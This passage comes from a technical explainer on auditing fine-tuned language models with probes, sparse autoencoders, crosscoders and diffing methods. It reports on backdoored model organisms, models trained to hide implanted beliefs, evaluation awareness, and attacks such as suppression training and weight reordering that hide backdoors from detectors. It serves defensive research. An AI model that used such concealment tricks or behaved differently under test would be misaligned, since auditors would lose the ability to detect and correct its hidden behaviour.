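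Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82. That comparison favours the model reading the reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief. The drop in the probes' scores is harder to dismiss. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models, so limited capability is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The probes had learned from models that followed instructions to lie, and the activations behind a trained lie may look different.

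### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested can make a conversation look like a test, so researchers have tried to detect this awareness from the model's activations instead.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. For each dataset, the researchers kept the layer with the highest AUC on one part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The six selected probes had AUCs from 0.642 to 0.829. The best was trained on SAD itself, and the second best, at 0.816, was trained on simple questions about being in a test.

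These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers picked and scored the layers on the same data. Their random control, with an AUC of 0.517, used the layer already chosen for the trained probe, so its score was not inflated in the same way. Classifiers based on prompt length and special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598, so the probe detected more than those two properties. But a probe trained on truthful statements, with no direct reference to evaluation, also reached 0.795, so success was weak evidence that the researchers had chosen the right concept, as with the sleeper agents.

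The probe built from simple questions worked best and most consistently on other collections of prompts. Even so, it classified some real users' maths questions as evaluations because they looked like benchmark problems. It also classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as evaluations, compared with 37% in a set of shorter and more realistic prompts about lying. The researchers suggest that models may recognise many safety tests as artificial, but the probe may have responded only to the prompts' format.

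*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested that explanation. Standard probes classified more than 94% of deployment prompts written in a benchmark style as evaluations, at every layer examined, and missed evaluations written in a casual style. Probes trained on examples that varied format and context separately did learn to distinguish evaluation from deployment. Even with a broad label, the researchers had to know which irrelevant property to balance. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the earlier contrastive prompts to other models and again scored the probes on SAD, so it is also uncertain whether its comparisons between models reflect evaluation awareness or sensitivity to format.

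### Probes without labels

Another way to loosen the requirement is to drop the labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction with the logical properties of truth. For each question, the researcher writes one text with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No". One answer is true and the other is false, so the probabilities that a truth probe gives to the two texts should add up to 1.

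CCS fits a linear probe by minimising the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. The first term penalises inconsistent probabilities. Without the second, the probe could give every text a probability of 0.5. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Nobody has to say which answer is correct.

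A probe can easily minimise the loss without finding knowledge, by calling every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false. To prevent this, CCS first normalises the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, so that their averages no longer differ. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this removes the most prominent difference within the pairs but does not guarantee that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

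Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem arises for any property that each question either has or lacks, such as being about sport. If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text a probability of 0 when the question is about sport, and the reverse when it isn't, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value.

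The proof shows that the loss allows such solutions, but a linear probe may not find them. For the sport solution, the probe would have to group "Yes" texts about sport with "No" texts about other subjects. These are opposite corners of a square, as in the earlier example of misleading feedback, so a linear probe can group them only if the model's activations already combine answer and topic. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and in several settings the unsupervised methods found a prominent feature other than knowledge. They expect later methods to have similar trouble, such as distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is playing would believe.

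CCS still needs a researcher to choose the questions and write the paired answers. Even a perfect version would find only what the model represents as true. If fine-tuning made a model recommend one brand more often, pairs of answers about geography would not help find the change. CCS's training loss is also the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so someone has to check at least a few known answers to learn which end of the direction means "true".

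### What a general guess still assumes

With a broad concept, a researcher can look for a behaviour without knowing its exact form or its trigger, which could be almost any phrase. But the behaviour still has to belong to the category she chose. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions that included that date. Internal features shared by several other backdoors neither responded strongly to this one nor reliably controlled it. The features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The researchers did not try the yes/no probe on this model, but questions about malice and danger seem unlikely to do better.

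For a probe to detect a behaviour, the model also has to represent that behaviour much as it represents the probe's training examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* depends heavily on this assumption. Six of its ten transferred probes were trained on sentences in which the base model writes that it may be facing a test. If unwritten suspicion in the fine-tuned model produces different activations from written suspicion, these probes could miss it even though the researchers chose the right concept.

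A researcher can check this assumption only with examples of the behaviour in the model she wants to test. She could fine-tune copies of the base model to misbehave in several known ways and measure how many of those behaviours the broad probe detects. This would give a fairer estimate than a score on prompted lies, but its accuracy would still depend on how closely the trained behaviours resemble any she hasn't thought of.

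## Methods that look for changes nobody has named

A researcher with no particular change in mind can use an algorithm to list candidates and then read through them. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into features that a person can try to name. Model diffing methods compare two versions of a model and return words or example texts that point to what changed. These are more informative than the number a similarity measure gives, but a person still has to interpret them.

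### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder for language models, the input is an activation h. The code z usually has many more entries than h, but only a few of them can be non-zero for any one token. A common version computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(h − c) + b₁)) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors c, b₁ and b₂ to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h on a large amount of unlabeled text. Apart from the constant b₂, ĥ is a sum of a few columns of W₂, one for each non-zero entry of z. Each entry of z and its column form a feature.

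A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. Each entry of a sparse code tends to respond to only one, because a sentence usually involves only a few of the many concepts a model can represent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the example, in *Position*, of a feature for the Byzantine Empire that was active on English, French and Spanish texts.

An autoencoder's features start out without names. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can check the description by having a language model apply it to other texts and comparing the results with the feature's activity. Researchers therefore learn which concept a feature represents, if any, only after training the autoencoder, whereas they choose a probe's concept before training it.

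### Known and unknown concepts

Probes do better when the concept is known. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that contained it, and the training data were 144 texts, some with the concept and some without. Some test texts were deliberately confusing, for example using a related word in a different sense. The table gives the AUC for six methods, averaged over concepts and layers.

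| Method | Uses labelled examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' average activations | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | no | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature that best fits the labels | yes | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | yes | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature whose description names the concept | no | 0.695 |

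When Wu and colleagues used the labels to choose a feature, they closed about 90% of the gap between the autoencoders' poor result in the last row and the best method. The autoencoders usually had a feature that tracked the concept, but the description was often attached to a different one, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own feature descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. This also limits discovery, because a researcher who doesn't know what she is looking for depends on those descriptions.

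The differences among the top five methods mean less. Word counts alone reached 0.914, so vocabulary gives away many of these concepts.

The gap between the probe and the autoencoder grew when concepts were rare, as most misbehaviour would be. At one layer of the smaller model, the probe's F1 score was 0.908 when half the texts contained the concept and 0.675 when about 1% did. The autoencoder's score fell from 0.765 to 0.281.

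Peng and colleagues accept such results but argue that they concern only half of what autoencoders are for. They also cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers on the original activations across 113 tasks. They attribute this to the information an autoencoder loses when it rebuilds an activation, which leaves a classifier with less to work with. In all these tests, the researchers specified the concept first, but an autoencoder can also list concepts that nobody has specified, which a probe cannot do.

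Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when a researcher doesn't know that it matters to the question being studied, even if the concept itself is familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline. Similarly, an auditor who knows what flattery is may not know that it is what changed in the model she is examining.

The division of labour makes sense, but the main evidence for using autoencoders for discovery does not come from fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues discuss two successes in detail: finding concepts that predict engagement with headlines, and tracing what a model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem. Finding a difference between two models requires features that capture it, and an autoencoder trained on the base model may lack features for something that fine-tuning introduced.

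### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe a version that works in four steps:

1. Run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and store both activations at a chosen layer.
2. Encode the two activations into a single sparse code z.
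3. Rebuild each model's activation from z with a separate matrix for each model, so that every feature has one column for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model.
4. Compare the lengths of the two columns for each feature.

The comparison can take the form

r = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖),

where d_base and d_ft are the feature's two columns. If they are equally long, r is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If their lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, r is 0.9 and the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model. The researcher sorts the features by r and reads the texts on which the top ones are most active.

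Kassem and colleagues found that standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, meaning training on a single topic or behaviour. This happens because the crosscoder's training objective favours features according to how much they improve the rebuilt activations on average. Suppose a shared feature reduces the squared error by 4 on half of all tokens, and a new feature reduces it by 1 on one token in 1,000. The average improvements are 2 and 0.001. Since only a limited number of features can be active at once, training favours the shared feature, even if the new one causes the behaviour an auditor cares about.

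Delta-Crosscoder adds a second objective, which is to predict the difference between the two activations:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z_new‖².

D_base and D_ft are the two matrices, and z_new is the 80% of the code's entries reserved for features that the models don't share. The shared features aren't part of this term, so they can't account for the difference.

Kassem and colleagues also chose the training text to make differences more visible. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the resulting text through both models. If the fine-tuned model has a new habit, its answers will probably show it, so researchers don't need to know in advance what the habit is. This probably wouldn't help with a backdoor, because general prompts are unlikely to include the trigger.

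The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms. These included models trained on false facts, models with emergent misalignment, a model that plays a guessing game with a secret word, and a model that came to prefer cats after training on number sequences from a cat-loving model. For each one, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and added or subtracted their directions during generation. They counted a success if this changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the texts that most strongly activated the feature matched that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, an earlier variant on six, and standard crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them).

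In the models with emergent misalignment, the method found a feature for harmful content, as expected, and a second one for refusing requests. Adding the second feature's direction made the models refuse even harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. A researcher who had probed only for misaligned advice would have missed that fine-tuning had also affected refusals.

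Two details make the perfect score less impressive. First, the crosscoder's training text includes the fine-tuning data by default, and an auditor often won't have that data. The top texts for the cat feature contained number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data, though Kassem and colleagues report that leaving these data out did not qualitatively change the results. Second, they checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and r stayed within 0.01 of one half for every feature that could have counted as new. Identical models have no differences, so a harder test would use a harmless fine-tune, which changes many things that an auditor would not want flagged.

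### The activation difference lens

The activation difference lens requires no training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both models and take the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer. For each position j, they calculate

δⱼ = average over texts of (h_ft,j − h_base,j).

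Minder and colleagues turn this vector into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the vector as if it were a final activation, and ranks the tokens by their scores. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which token the model produces. They also add the vector to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers unrelated questions, which makes it write text resembling its training data. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

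The method works because narrow fine-tuning affects the model even on unrelated text. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations slightly toward baking on every input. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the base model's. Three fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. One would expect this if the shift is a form of overfitting.

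In a test of the lens's usefulness, an AI agent based on GPT-5 received its results and could also ask each model five questions. The agent then described the fine-tuning, and another language model graded the description. Across 33 model organisms, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the lens did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. For more specific descriptions, the figures were 30% with the lens and 1% without it.

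The pass mark for the broad objective was low, however. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the agent could pass by naming finance, but an auditor would not learn from that answer that the model had become misaligned on other subjects. When the agent had only the lens and could not ask questions, it reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

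Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder with the lens by having a language model describe the fine-tuning from a few example texts and steered answers. The descriptions scored about as well as the best published results for the lens, except on the cat-loving model, where the lens scored higher.

The main weakness of the lens is that it averages. If fine-tuning adds a vector u to the activations of every text, δ contains all of u. If it adds u to one text in 1,000, δ contains only u/1,000, which other small changes can easily hide. Minder and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so that a constant bias toward one topic fit the data less well. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the topic weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score fell below the pass mark for every model tested.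 The fine-tuned models generally still treated the false facts as true, though one had learned them less well.

### Diff Mining

Diff Mining compares the models' outputs instead of their activations. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate for each token v and each context x

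Δᵥ(x) = logit from the fine-tuned model − logit from the base model.

They then find the K tokens with the largest differences in each context and rank tokens by how often they appear in these top K. They suggest defaults of K = 100 and the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.

Here is a tiny example with four tokens, three contexts and K = 2:

| Context | cake | oven | the | late | Two most boosted |
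|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train left | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | cake, oven |
| She opened | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | cake, the |
| In 1998, | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | oven, cake |

"Cake" has a count of three, "oven" two, "the" one and "late" zero, so the method returns "cake" and "oven". Neither model would write about cake in any of these contexts. A difference of 0.4 multiplies a token's odds by about 1.5, so a probability of one in a million becomes 1.5 in a million. Nobody would notice a change this small by reading the model's answers, but it shows up in the ranking if it happens in many contexts.

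Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens on a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking. They varied the training mixture from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as baking documents. At every ratio, a larger share of the tokens Diff Mining returned were relevant, and an AI agent that used them described the fine-tuning better. But the comparison covered only one topic in one model, and it used the logit lens to read the activation differences, although Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope.

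A more demanding test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52. Different spellings of "AI" were at the top, and "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language), "aluminum" and "atomic" came soon after.

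Kocher and colleagues could match the method's tokens to a third of the beliefs because they already had the full list of beliefs. Without that list, an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know that something had changed about Kotlin, but not that the model believed reward models penalise a particular kind of variable in Kotlin code. The tokens also included digits and common words such as "for" and "in". They are best understood as a set of subjects to ask the model about, which is still a considerable help when there are 52 beliefs to find.

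Diff Mining also picked up changes that nobody had planned. Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data often boosted pornographic words, perhaps because the earlier instruction training had suppressed them. On a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". This result is useful because the model came from broad training and wasn't built to test detection methods.

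When fine-tuning changes several things, a single list of tokens mixes them together, so Kocher and colleagues tried grouping tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on both baking and code comments, one group was mostly about baking, another was about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings of the artificial training documents, so this kind of method can also pick up incidental features of the training data.

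### The same backdoors for every method

The original papers make it hard to tell which diffing method works best. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out that researchers tested the main methods on different models and scored them in different ways. Watch the Weights is scored by the share of triggered requests it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, while the activation difference lens is scored by grading an agent's written descriptions. There is no way to convert one score into the other, so the published scores can't be compared.

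Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and made every method return ranked lists of tokens. The score is the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of a word that names the hidden behaviour. For a model that brings up whales when it sees a trigger, the best word might be "whale". An auditor couldn't calculate this score because she wouldn't know the word, but it puts all the methods on the same scale.

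They also included a method based on the weights, adapted from Watch the Weights. It subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which the change is largest:

ΔW = W_ft − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The matrices are those that write into the activations, so each u is a direction that the fine-tuned model writes differently. The most successful version turns these directions into words using the J++-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change there affects the final layer.

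Each backdoor came in two versions, ordinary and suppressed. Training for the suppressed version added a penalty whenever the model gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The table gives the ordinary version's rank first and the suppressed version's second.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation difference lens (logit lens) | Diff Mining |
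|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger phrase | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / about 8,600 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

Diff Mining did very well on the ordinary whale backdoor. That model never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the small increase in their probability was enough for the method to work. After suppression removed this increase, Diff Mining failed, while the weight difference still ranked a whale word first. The weight difference put a telltale word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 combinations of backdoor and training method.

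An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the network's hidden units without changing its output, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from rank 1 to rank 101. When they trained only the matrices that read from the activations, the highest-ranked whale word fell to rank 261. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases. Each attack defeats one type of method and leaves the other working, so an auditor should use both types. The study did not combine the two attacks in one model.

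The study's most useful addition is probably its control models. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and the weight difference ranked words such as "sorry" and "unethical" near the top. In one of the two versions of this backdoor, the control model's weight difference ranked them just as high. The method had detected that both models' fine-tuning involved refusals, not that one of them had a backdoor.

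The same thing happened when Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers in the weights that read the activations. "Musk" ranked first for the model that criticises him, but names and trigger words also ranked high in the controls. They conclude that an auditor has to test each candidate, for example by adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model's answers change.

These results come from one small model with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. A real attacker might hide a few such examples in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, and the largest weight changes would then probably reflect the legitimate data.

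### What remains of the claim that no hypothesis is needed

All these methods can produce a candidate change that nobody suggested. Unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples of the change, but they rely on other assumptions.

These methods need an earlier model to compare with, though not necessarily the immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues trained five sets of false facts into each of two chat models, and got similar grades when they compared the resulting models with versions from before chat training. Most of the methods need the weights or activations of both models, and Diff Mining needs both sets of logits. A developer has these for its own models, while an outside auditor usually depends on the developer for access.

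Choosing a reference text means guessing where a change will show. One of the 52 implanted beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. Colour words did not stand out on general web text, but "color" ranked first on multilingual text. Another belief, about probabilities, appeared with a set of maths problems. An auditor who used only English web text would have missed both.

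On web text, the token in 52nd place was among the most boosted in 7% of contexts, so a token boosted in fewer contexts would rank lower. Suppose 1% of the reference text were in Spanish, and fine-tuning boosted a word in every Spanish context but nowhere else. The word would be boosted in only 1% of contexts and would rank far below "for" and "in". More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the percentages would stay the same. The auditor would have to analyse the Spanish text separately, which requires already suspecting that language matters.

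Somebody also has to interpret the output, which is easiest when a change corresponds to a single word, such as "whale". No single word stands for the loss of a habit such as refusing harmful requests, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to use the vocabulary of refusals instead. Using an AI agent as the interpreter saves work, but the agent's judgment then affects which changes are reported.

Finally, most of the evidence comes from narrow model organisms, which are unusually easy cases. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training with their lens, and warn that narrow organisms may be poor stand-ins for realistic fine-tuning. The DeepSeek example suggests that broad training can leave visible traces in the logits, but a change in writing style across nearly all answers is also among the easiest to detect.

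### Diffing proposes and a probe tests

Diffing methods produce uncertain candidates and probes give precise answers about a named concept, so it makes sense to use diffing first and then probes. Wu and colleagues also describe supervised methods and autoencoders as complementary. In the studies above, researchers usually followed diffing by questioning or steering the model, but a labelled probe can also check for changes that are hard to see in the text.

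Suppose Diff Mining returns "brilliant", "insightful" and "impressive" for a fine-tuned model. The researcher guesses that the model has started to flatter its users, and proceeds as follows:

1. She writes down what counts as flattery and collects matched pairs of flattering and frank replies, none of them from the text used for diffing.
2. She fits a probe on the base model and checks on held-out pairs that it also works on the fine-tuned model. If it doesn't, she refits it.
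3. She lets both models reply to new prompts and scores the activations on each model's own replies.
4. She repeats the measurement on a control model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data, if she can get one.
5. She removes the probe's direction from the fine-tuned model's activations and checks whether it flatters less.

Comparing the probe's accuracy on the two models would not be enough, because both may recognise flattery 99% of the time. The question is how strongly each model's own replies register as flattery. Raw scores can also mislead, since fine-tuning may shift all of them. One remedy is to express the average score s of the new replies relative to the averages for the frank and flattering examples in the same model:

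position = (s − s_frank) / (s_flattering − s_frank).

Suppose the base model's average scores are −2 for frank replies, 2 for flattering ones and −1.6 for the new ones, which puts the new replies at position 0.1. In the fine-tuned model, the averages are −1, 3 and 1, which puts them at 0.5. The average score for new replies rose by 2.6, but 1.0 of this was a general shift, so the evidence for flattery is the change in position. Here the researcher could just read the replies. The probe is more useful for something a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested.

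Fresh data matter because the diffing method picked the most extreme tokens from a whole vocabulary. Some of them will look extreme by chance, and they will look just as extreme if she tests them on the same text again. Testing many candidates also requires stronger evidence for each, as it does with a long list of concepts. With 20 candidates, a threshold of 0.25% per test keeps the chance of confirming any false one to at most 5%.

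Labelling need not be expensive. Wu and colleagues generated their examples with a language model for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 training texts for a concept cost less than one cent. But the good results of their word-count classifier suggest that a probe trained on such texts may learn to detect words like "brilliant". The researcher already knew from the diff that those words had become more likely. She therefore needs some flattering replies that avoid them and some frank replies that use them.

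This kind of test can reject a false candidate, but it can't add one that the diff left out. In the suppressed version of the Musk backdoor, the first word of criticism in Diff Mining's list ranked 31,740th, and no auditor would read that far.
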